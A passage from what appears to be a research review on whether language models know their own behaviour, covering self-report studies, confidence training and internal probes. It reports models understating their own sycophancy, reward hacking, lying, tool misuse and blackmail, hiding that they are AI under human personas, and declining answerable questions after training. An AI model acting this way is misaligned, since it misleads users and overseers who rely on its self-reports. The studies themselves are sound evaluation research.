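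The models described themselves consistently, but their self-descriptions had a mean correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (interval −0.07 to 0.18). Unreliable ratings do not explain this, since caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, had a correlation of −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with 25 models the interval still included zero.

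Contreras also found that checking self-descriptions with AI judges can be misleading. On responsiveness, which covers engaging with users and adapting to them, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was significant in only one test (p = 0.04), so the result needs repeating.

### A bias in the model's favour

Blandfort and Pawar find that a model's idea of itself affects the rates it gives for its own behaviour. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19). Seeing the exact items reduced this difference to 9 points. On accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, models rated themselves higher than AI in general. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the final results,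 so its findings are weaker than the claims they had fixed in advance.

A rate lower than the general one may be correct. The table below shows the average error in each case. A negative number means the models predicted less misbehaviour than occurred.

| Behaviour | Error about itself | Error about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| Reward hacking | −0.02 | +0.31 |
| Breaking airline policy | −0.12 | −0.05 |
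| Misuse of tools under pressure | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Lying under pressure | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Blackmail, leaking and similar acts | −0.33 | −0.17 |

The largest shift is on reward hacking, where the models' average estimate was almost right for themselves and far too high for AI in general. The mean shift across the other five behaviours is about 0.11. On the most serious behaviours, models understated both rates, but understated their own more. Over all nine evaluations, the typical error was slightly smaller for self-reports (0.25) than for general reports (0.27). Asking about AI in general therefore removes much of the average understatement but does not make individual predictions more accurate.

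Models might know about their bad behaviour but not admit it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. They showed a model a list of behaviours, with or without the sensitive one, and asked only how many it would engage in. The difference between the two counts gives an estimated rate for the sensitive behaviour without the model having to admit to it directly. These estimates did not correlate with actual behaviour (0.00, interval −0.09 to 0.10), so reluctance to admit bad behaviour cannot be the whole problem.

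The wording of the question seems to explain part of the gap between what models say they would do and what they do. A Gemini model estimated its reward hacking at 75% on average when the description was vague, and at 0% when the description made clear that the behaviour meant choosing a wrong answer for points. Llama 4 Maverick denied misusing tools when asked formally. When the researchers asked in slang and added that models do this all the time, its answers correlated with its behaviour at about 0.47. The same wording did not have this effect on other models.

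### Larger models and correct denials

Frontier models did not clearly know themselves better than smaller models did. On four evaluations where the frontier models' behaviour varied enough for a comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. This does not rule out a useful gain from scale, because an improvement of 0.17 would be large compared with the overall score of 0.04. Blandfort and Pawar had planned to claim that there was no meaningful advantage only if the upper end of the interval was below 0.05. It was not, so they weakened the claim.

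Of the twelve entries, the ones with higher accuracy on exam questions tended to give better self-reports (r = 0.48). However, the correlation was not statistically significant, and six of the entries are three models, each counted twice. When frontier models were shown the exact items, they did no better on questions about themselves than on questions about AI in general.

The scoring also leaves out some correct predictions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the 24 conditions that tested for blackmail, leaking and letting a person die. A prediction of 0% would be correct here, but a correlation can't be calculated when the behaviour doesn't vary, so the researchers excluded these results.

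Even so, a developer may learn little from a correct denial. On the test of tool misuse under pressure, all twelve entries gave the same flat denial, but nine of them did misuse tools. The denial was correct for the other three in the conditions tested, but a developer could not have used it to tell them from the nine. Those three may also behave worse in real use if they had recognised that they were being tested.

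Running a model on new scenarios was not always a better guide to its behaviour than asking it. The researchers had another model write scenarios from a description, then watched how each model behaved in them. This method scored only 0.14 overall, but it scored 0.56 for blackmail and similar acts, where self-reports scored 0.19.

### Preferences that carry over into advice

Stated preferences can predict behaviour very well when the behaviour is close to the original question. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave five unnamed frontier models pairs from a list of 72 possible donation recipients and asked which they preferred. In separate conversations, the models were asked which of two recipients a user should donate to. The two resulting rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000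 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

Preferences also predicted refusals. The models needed more attempts to give usable donation advice about recipients they preferred less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Nobody had told them to act on their preferences, and because the conversations were separate, they could not simply have been staying consistent with an earlier answer.

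The link was much weaker when the models had a task to perform. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear effect. The differences were under one percentage point. On longer tasks that required tools or hacking skills, preferences had no detectable effect, but this test used only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect.

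These results fit those of Blandfort and Pawar. Choosing a favourite charity and recommending one are nearly the same judgement, so being consistent between them is easier than predicting one's own behaviour under pressure. Slama and colleagues did not compare each model's preferences with the other models' preferences. If all five models liked similar charities, one model's preferences would predict another's advice, and a strong correlation would not be evidence of knowledge specific to the model. The correlation would still be useful for predicting what advice users would get.

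Other experiments suggest that a model's preferences can affect how hard it tries without affecting how often it succeeds. In one, described in *Value Leakage* (2026), an agent had to send money to a recipient through a tool that always failed. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it would like a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

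In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models expressed more concern for other people and the environment when asked about their preferences than they showed in three social dilemma games, where they favoured their own payoff more strongly. Some of that difference may come from poor decisions in the games, so the researchers modelled preferences and decision errors separately.

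### Neutral answers and shared conversations

How much a model's stated and revealed preferences differ depends heavily on which answers it is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, to get a stated ranking of 16 values. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas.

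When the models had to pick a side both in stating their values and in the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely. Letting them answer "equal" or "depends" when they stated their values raised the correlation for many models, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Letting them give those answers in the dilemmas brought it close to zero or below for many models.

Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings. When models can answer neutrally about their values, comparisons where they have no firm view drop out, and the remaining preferences predict their choices better. In the dilemmas, many models chose the neutral option so often that too few choices remained to rank. The near-zero correlations reflect how few choices could be ranked and are poor evidence that models act against their values. More capable models' stated values matched their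 choices more closely only when neutral answers were allowed for the stated values alone, so the apparent effect of capability also depends on the format.

A further test placed each model's own stated ranking of its values in its instructions before the dilemmas, to see whether the reminder would help the model act on them. A few small models became modestly more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models tested. Including the ranking was not enough to make models use it, though a list of 16 ranked values may be hard to apply to a dilemma.

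Models can look more consistent than they are when they are questioned and tested in the same conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards specific behaviours and then tested those behaviours. For sycophancy, the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was 0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. For honesty, which they tested by looking at how models stated and revised their confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

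The models' statements about sycophancy were fairly stable from one conversation to the next, but their behaviour was not. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that answering the questions influenced what the models did next. A developer usually wants to predict behaviour in later conversations, which don't include the earlier statement. With all the tasks combined, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between statements and behaviour across separate conversations.

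In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most of the models tested took actions that they said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

### Saying that it is an AI

Predicting future behaviour is hard, so a model may predict wrongly because it doesn't know what it will do. It is easier to check whether a model knows it is an AI. Diep (2026), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models four questions about the source and limits of their expertise. With neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of responses. When the instructions gave them a human professional role, they did so in 36.2%.

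Disclosure varied widely by role, averaging 60.1% for a financial advisor, 34.3% for a small business owner, 26.5% for a classical musician and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. In one conversation, a model in the neurosurgeon role described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. Diep used only one prompt for each role, describing the neurosurgeon as renowned, with 25 years of experience, and the financial advisor as having helped hundreds of clients. The figures do not isolate the effect of profession because the prompts also differed in these other details.

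Diep then changed the instructions for the neurosurgeon role in a separate experiment.

| Instructions | Responses that disclosed being an AI |
|---|---|
| Original role | 22.7% |
| Role described as roleplay | 12.4% |
| Added instruction always to prioritise honesty | 26.2% |
| Added permission to answer honestly about its true nature | 66.6% |

The models plainly had the relevant knowledge, and many of them used it when given one sentence of permission. Much of their silence probably came from following the role, since the original instructions told them they were human professionals and nobody asked them directly whether they were an AI. A general instruction to be honest had little effect, perhaps because it didn't specify whether staying in character counted as dishonest.

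Permission raised disclosure by more than 10 percentage points in 12 of the 16 models, but its effect ranged from a fall of 8.0 points to a rise of 89.5. A developer would therefore have to test the exact model and instructions that users will encounter. The test for disclosure is also lenient, because a response counts if it acknowledges being an AI anywhere, even if it then claims years of surgical experience.

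## Training experiments: whether taught self-knowledge reaches new domains and changes behaviour

Without specific training, models asked about their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general. Training a model to know itself better is of limited use if it works only on the subjects in the training data, or if the model goes on acting as before. The main evidence that such training can reach new domains comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who taught GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence. Both models also improved somewhat at this on questions from fields outside the training data, such as medicine and law, but not when asked about their confidence in a different way. There is less evidence that such training changes what a model does.

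### Turning repeated answers into confidence targets

Steyvers and colleagues used the variation in a model's answers to estimate how likely it was to answer each question correctly, which an answer key doesn't show. They asked each question 10 times, with settings that let the answers differ, and used the share matching the most common answer as a consistency score. If six of the ten answers agree, the score is 0.6. For trivia questions, where one answer can have several wordings, another model first grouped the answers by meaning.

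A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so the researchers did not use this score as the target. For each level of consistency, they measured how often the most common answer was right:

target confidence = accuracy at that level of consistency + a little random noise

On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with up to ten options, a consistency of 0.8 might correspond to an accuracy of only 0.35. Adding noise of at most 0.05 in either direction during training kept the model from repeating a few fixed numbers. On trivia questions, GPT-4.1-mini gave 81 different confidence values after training with noise and 12 after training without it, but calibration and discrimination were about the same.

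Each training example paired the target with the model's most common answer, right or wrong, so the model learned no new facts. Its accuracy hardly changed, which means any gain in discrimination did not come from getting more questions right.

When the researchers used the raw consistency score as the target, discrimination was just as good, but ECE was 0.27 higher. A model can therefore learn to rank its answers from its own consistency alone, but it needs graded answers to learn how much to discount that consistency.

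### Gains within and beyond the training domains

Training lowered GPT-4.1-mini's ECE by 0.57 and raised its AUC by 0.17 on new questions from the three training domains (exam questions, school mathematics and trivia). The researchers then used three unfamiliar benchmarks to test a version trained on all three domains.

| Benchmark | AUC before | AUC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
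| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Across the three benchmarks, AUC rose by 0.05 (interval 0.02 to 0.07) and ECE fell by 0.03 (interval 0.00 to 0.06). These gains are hard to reconcile with the view that self-knowledge stays within the domain where a model learned it. They are also small, and could easily have not shown up in MIRROR's transfer index, which cannot distinguish weak transfer from none.

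The two ECE figures, 0.57 and 0.03, make the loss between domains look larger than it was. In the training domains, the researchers had removed from both the training and test sets many of the questions that the model always answered the same way. The model got the remaining questions wrong more often, so before training it looked extremely overconfident, with an ECE of 0.75 on school mathematics. Its average ECE on the three unfamiliar benchmarks was only 0.22, which left much less error to remove. Measured by AUC, which gives a fairer comparison, a little under a third of the gain carried over.

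Calibration got worse on TruthfulQA even though discrimination improved, possibly because consistency means different things on different questions. A discount that suits ten-option exam questions may be far too large for TruthfulQA's two-option questions. A developer who uses such a model in a new field can expect it to rank its answers a little better, but would need to check its calibration again.

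### Rating one answer and comparing two

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right, using the question they answered more consistently as the target. The skill transferred to new domains. On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini's chance of picking the question it answered more consistently rose by 0.07. When it got only one of the two questions right, its chance of picking that question rose by 0.05.

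Neither kind of training helped with the other task. After training on comparisons, the model's AUC when rating single answers changed by −0.02 (interval −0.04 to 0.01), and its ECE did not change. After training on ratings, it was slightly worse at picking the question it answered more consistently and no better at picking the one it got right. Llama's training did not transfer either. The researchers conclude that the models learned two separate routines instead of two ways to express one estimate.

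The tasks also differ in timing. The model rates its confidence after answering a question, but compares two questions before answering either. This difference may explain the failure to transfer. Asking the model to compare the questions after answering both would distinguish this explanation from the other one.

Training on both ratings and comparisons improved ratings more than training on ratings alone. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUC by a further 0.03 and lowered its ECE by a further 0.04, and Llama gained about as much. On comparisons, the chance of picking the more consistent question rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for GPT-4.1-mini but fell from 0.69 to 0.66 for Llama. Some of the benefit may come from the extra training examples rather than the mixture of tasks.

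The researchers leave abstention (deciding whether to answer at all) to future work. Learning one kind of confidence judgement did not improve another, so it may not improve abstention either.

### Whose confidence the model learns

Earlier work had found that broad training data helps. When Kadavath and colleagues trained models only on trivia, the models' predictions of their own success were still informative on other tasks, especially in larger models, but most were too low. Training on more kinds of task helped greatly, though the models then tended to be overconfident. Similarly, when Steyvers and colleagues trained comparisons on only one domain, performance on the others improved little and sometimes fell.

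In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues found that training models to estimate whether an answer was right worked almost as well with about 1,000 graded answers as with 20,000. The estimates worked about as well on social science, which the training data hardly covered, as on other subjects. They also worked well when the researchers trained the models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on open-ended ones, or the reverse.

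These estimates could come from spotting topics where a model often fails, or from judging the answer itself. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues kept each question and its original grade but replaced the model's answer with a wrong one. A model trained on this data could learn only which questions tend to go with errors. It did surprisingly well, but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers, so both explanations seem partly right.

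Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether this counts as self-knowledge. Mistral 7B learned to judge LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 learned to judge its own. Such estimates are still useful, and a developer could use one strong model to check several others. But even if trained confidence transfers, that does not show that a model has special access to its own abilities. Steyvers and colleagues took their targets from each model's own answers, but another model trained on those targets might have done as well.

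### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* addresses this doubt with questions whose answers depend on the model. A typical question gives the model the start of a sentence and asks for the second character of the text it would write next, without letting it write that text first. After training on 30,000 such examples, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on new sets of prompts, though the questions covered the same features as in training.

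Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted them with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama did (49.4% against 36.6%), so the advantage in self-prediction does not come from one model being more capable. More training data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples.

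*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to tests of this kind. Models with different training data or learning biases may differ in how easily they learn to imitate a given model. If so, a model could have an advantage in predicting its own answers without introspecting.

A further experiment in *Looking Inward* partly answers this. After GPT-4o's self-prediction training, the researchers changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new questions about itself. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. It was therefore doing more than repeating memorised facts about its earlier behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model internally works out the start of its answer and then identifies the feature it was asked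 about.

This would also explain why models could not beat a simple guess when asked about the length of a response or the main character of a story they would write, since such outputs are too long to work out in one step. Models could learn to predict whether they would drop an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but they had no advantage over another model. Llama predicted its own sycophancy with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. The training also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, or help a model coordinate with copies of itself.

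Models can sometimes describe their own habits without being trained to do so. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* describes work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. The models could then describe these habits, for example by reporting that their code was insecure. A strong, newly trained habit is probably easier for a model to report than the mixed tendencies of an ordinary assistant.

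### A moving target

Blandfort and Pawar tried to train four models to know one such ordinary tendency, a bias towards saying yes. They asked models whether various statements or behaviours applied to them, wording some questions so that "yes" affirmed the behaviour and others so that "no" did. The bias is the difference in how often a model affirms the behaviour under the two wordings. It varies between models much more than their plain answers do, so general knowledge of AI helps little in predicting it.

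The researchers recorded how often each model said yes to questions in many groups. They then trained each model to state its rate for a group when shown a few examples from that group. All four models became better at predicting their bias on new categories of question, but the training also changed the bias.

Let B(M) be the behaviour of model M, and M₀ the original model. One round of training produces a new model:

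M₁ = M₀ trained to report B(M₀)

A model trained to describe its original behaviour may behave differently after the training, so its description is accurate only if its new behaviour is close to the original. If it isn't, a developer could go back to the original model, train it to describe the new behaviour instead, and repeat the process until the behaviour stops changing, though it might never stop.

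For Gemma 4 31B, one round was almost enough. Its behaviour changed little, and its predictions correlated at about 0.94 with its old behaviour and 0.95 with its new behaviour. Qwen2.5-72B changed more, and its predictions fitted its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). Llama-3.3-70B changed most, but the paper is inconsistent about its predictions. According to the text, they partly described its old behaviour, yet the published correlations are 0.74 with its old behaviour and 0.93 with its new behaviour. Either way, a developer should measure the model again after training before trusting its descriptions of itself.

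Training can also make a model easier to predict, which may look like better self-knowledge. On DiscrimEval, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But predictions based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more like them. This leaves a gain of 0.29 that may reflect self-knowledge. The remaining gain for the other three models was between 0.07 and 0.14. None of the training produced consistent gains on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

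Blandfort and Pawar then trained models in the style of *Looking Inward*, using 30,000 examples about single answers, and tested whether this also improved the models' reports of how they generally behave.

| Model | Accuracy in predicting a feature of its next answer | Mean r between self-reports and general behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
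| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting a single answer but hardly any better at describing their habits. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that a model already computes information about its next answer when it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect this information to the report. A habit is a rate of behaviour over hundreds of situations, which is not present in any one computation, so the model would have to memorise it as a fact about each type of question.

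It would also explain why trained confidence carried over to new domains in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues. A model's chance of being right on one question also concerns a single answer. Their training left accuracy almost unchanged, so the chances the model was learning to estimate hardly changed during training.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

One way to deal with a moving target is to grade a model's confidence against its latest answers throughout training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the outputs that earn more reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. They subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

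reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and q is the confidence the model states. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the penalty alone, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

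Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. In two-thirds of the examples they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs, so the answer was often uncertain. They then tested the model on six other question sets, including ones on mathematics, science and trivia.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
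|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the usual reward made calibration worse on the other datasets, while training with the new reward roughly halved the original error. Discrimination was almost as good on the other datasets (AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69). It transferred less well after training on mathematics, where AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on other subjects.

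A second model trained to grade the answers did not transfer as well as the model that graded itself. The second model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.07, close to the self-grading model's 0.03, but its AUROC fell from 0.66 on HotpotQA to 0.58 on the other datasets. The researchers suggest that the self-grading model may have transferred better because it had to keep adjusting as its accuracy improved.

The models also wrote out their reasons for doubt before stating their confidence, which improved calibration slightly. When the researchers removed this step, ECE rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the other sets. Adding the step to a model trained with the usual reward lowered its ECE only to 0.34 and 0.39, so most of the improvement came from the changed reward.

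An ECE of 0.21 is still a large error for anyone who relies on the model's confidence scores. Outside HotpotQA, the model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and gave more weight to the confident ones, which worked better than a simple majority vote. But the program that counted the votes chose the final answer, so the experiment does not show that the model itself would decline a question it expected to get wrong.

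### Choosing better after training

Training can change how models choose. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which a model chooses one of several buttons to press, 50 times in a row. Each button gives a different average reward, which the model has to discover. A standard algorithm for this game scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus if it has been pressed only a few times, and presses the button with the highest score.

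The researchers asked Gemma2 27B to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even when the calculation was right, it chose the best button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. This shows a gap between knowing the right action and taking it, but it doesn't test the model's knowledge of itself.

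Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, rewarding them for the payouts they received. Training brought both models' payouts closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button, and the 2-billion model tried more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing a new button further raised the share of buttons the 2-billion model tried, from 50% to 70%.

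They conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. But they measured the gap in the untrained 27-billion-parameter model and trained the two smaller ones. So the smaller models may have improved because they reasoned better about the game, because they followed their reasoning more closely, or both. Counting how often a trained model calculates the right button and then presses another would settle this.

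The larger model's problem may also be narrower than a general failure to act on what it knows. When the researchers had it try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the algorithm. It could use what it learned about the buttons, but was reluctant to press unfamiliar ones.

### Teaching a model to doubt itself

Developers also train models to have a character, often with examples of how that character talks. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, found that such training can change how often a model abstains. They had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained one version of each model on 343 reactions in the voice of a person who feels incapable, and another on reactions to the same events in the voice of a person who feels capable. The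 reactions contained no factual questions.

The researchers then gave both versions factual questions with "I don't know" as an option. In five sets of trained models, the "incapable" version chose that option more often, by 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points. Without the option, the two versions got about the same number of questions right, so the training had not removed knowledge. On questions both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to say "I don't know". It was also more likely to stop trying after someone told it an answer was wrong.

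Wu and colleagues predicted the effect on abstention before testing it. The result shows that changing a model's general view of its abilities can change its decisions, but the view they taught was false, and the model declined questions it could have answered. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, each "I don't know" saves a point when the model would have been wrong and gives one up when it would have been right. Training that makes a model more cautious on every question can therefore reduce its confident errors but also lower its score.

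After training, the model's judgements about other people shifted by about as much as its judgements about itself, so little of the change was specific to the model. In three of four models, putting the belief in the prompt, without training, was enough to make them say "I don't know" more often.

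## Confidence signals inside the model, read across domains

A model may hold information about its own errors that its reported confidence doesn't reflect. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers the model computes internally. Probes predict errors better than chance in many domains. A probe trained on factual questions usually works on similar factual questions, but tends to fail on mathematical word problems and other less similar tasks. Some researchers conclude that models have a separate signal for each kind of task, but probes can fail to transfer for other reasons.

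### How a probe works and how to test transfer

As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. To train a probe, researchers give the model many questions, save the activations from one layer at one point in the text, and mark each answer right or wrong. The probe learns which activations go with right answers, and the model does not change.

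Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest probes. They saved activations at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. They then took the average for questions the model went on to get right, and subtracted the average for those it got wrong:

w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. A new question with activations h gets a score for how far it lies along this direction from m, the midpoint of the two averages:

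score = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0), m is (2, 1), and a question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The score is positive, so the question looks more like those the model gets right than those it gets wrong. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups. Most of the other studies use logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the labels.

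Researchers test transfer by training a probe in one domain and testing it in another. They compare it with a probe trained in the second domain, because errors there may be hard for any probe to predict. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained probes to predict whether programs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B would pass their tests on two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks using software libraries).

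| Probe trained on | AUROC on LiveCodeBench | AUROC on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.656 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.697 | 0.688 |

The probe trained on LiveCodeBench scores much lower on BigCodeBench, but even a probe trained on BigCodeBench reaches only 0.688 there, so about 0.03 of the drop is due to transfer. The probe trained on BigCodeBench scores slightly higher on LiveCodeBench than on BigCodeBench, but 0.15 lower than the probe trained on LiveCodeBench.

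### Trivia, arithmetic and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each model's direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on five other question sets. For comparison, they trained a classifier that uses only a numerical summary of the question's text, and they asked each model to state its confidence. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

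| Test questions | Direction | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier did slightly better than the direction on TriviaQA but worse on most other sets, probably because it had learned which trivia topics the model tends to get wrong. The direction's better transfer suggests that the activations contain information beyond the question's topic.

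The direction worked on simple sums such as 5 plus 2 but failed on GSM8K, where problems take several steps. Errors on GSM8K were still partly predictable. When the researchers set a cut-off to turn scores into predictions, directions trained on GSM8K itself were right 65% to 67% of the time on that dataset, compared with about 50% for directions trained on TriviaQA.

A cut-off can also fail where the ranking transfers well. For Ministral 8B, the TriviaQA direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on the city questions, but its predictions were right only 50% of the time, compared with 77% for a direction trained on city questions. A developer would need some graded answers from the new domain to reset the cut-off, much as they would need to recheck the calibration of trained verbal confidence in a new field.

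### Probes for different tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) read activations at the end of the answer instead of at the end of the question. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets: three of mostly general knowledge (NQ, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), one of reading comprehension (SQuAD), one of biology (BioASQ) and two of mathematics (SVAMP and GSM8K). Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets. For most other pairs of datasets, a probe trained on one did substantially worse on the other than a probe trained on that other dataset.

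The researchers compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For Qwen, most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and NQ pair was above 0.7. Probes with similar directions tended to transfer better (r = 0.59), but similarity accounted for only about 35% of the variation in how much performance they lost.

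More varied training did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six tasks did markedly worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. A mixture of 16 small neural networks, with another component choosing between them for each input, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

Azizian and colleagues wanted their probes to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. With ordinary cut-offs, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average and 52% of right ones. With a more cautious method, they accepted 9% of wrong answers but only 24% of right ones.

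*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) examines single neurons, the small computing units inside each layer. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers were enough to predict hallucination, defined in this study as any wrong answer. Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers to select such neurons in six domains, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions per domain. The table gives AUROC averaged over the models, and the last column also averages over the classifiers from the other five domains.

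| Test domain | Classifier from the same domain | Classifiers from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Law | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Finance | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | 0.802 | 0.590 |
| Moral judgement | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| Code | 0.585 | 0.515 |
| All domains | 0.783 | 0.563 |

The classifier's score falls from 0.283 above chance to 0.063 above chance, a loss of 78%. Vaddi and Vaddi put the loss at about 28% because they measure the score from zero rather than from chance, which is 0.5. The code results are weak evidence about transfer, because classifiers trained on code barely worked even on code itself.

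Law and science were the main exception. Classifiers trained on science scored 0.722 on law, and those trained on law scored 0.698 on science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects involve similar logical reasoning. But both datasets are also multiple choice, so the shared format could explain the result just as well.

Some classifiers did much worse than chance. One trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgement for Nemotron 4B, which the researchers take as a sign that the same neurons play opposite roles in the two domains. The classifier may instead have detected which answer the model was about to give. If a model's mistakes are mostly "yes" in one domain and mostly "no" in another, a neuron that is active before "yes" will predict errors in the first domain and right answers in the second. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 questions.

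### Question difficulty or the model's own state

A probe, like a model's stated confidence, may reflect how hard a question is for any model, or something specific to the model being probed, such as whether it has recalled the fact it needs. These two kinds of information may transfer differently, so researchers use several baselines to separate them.

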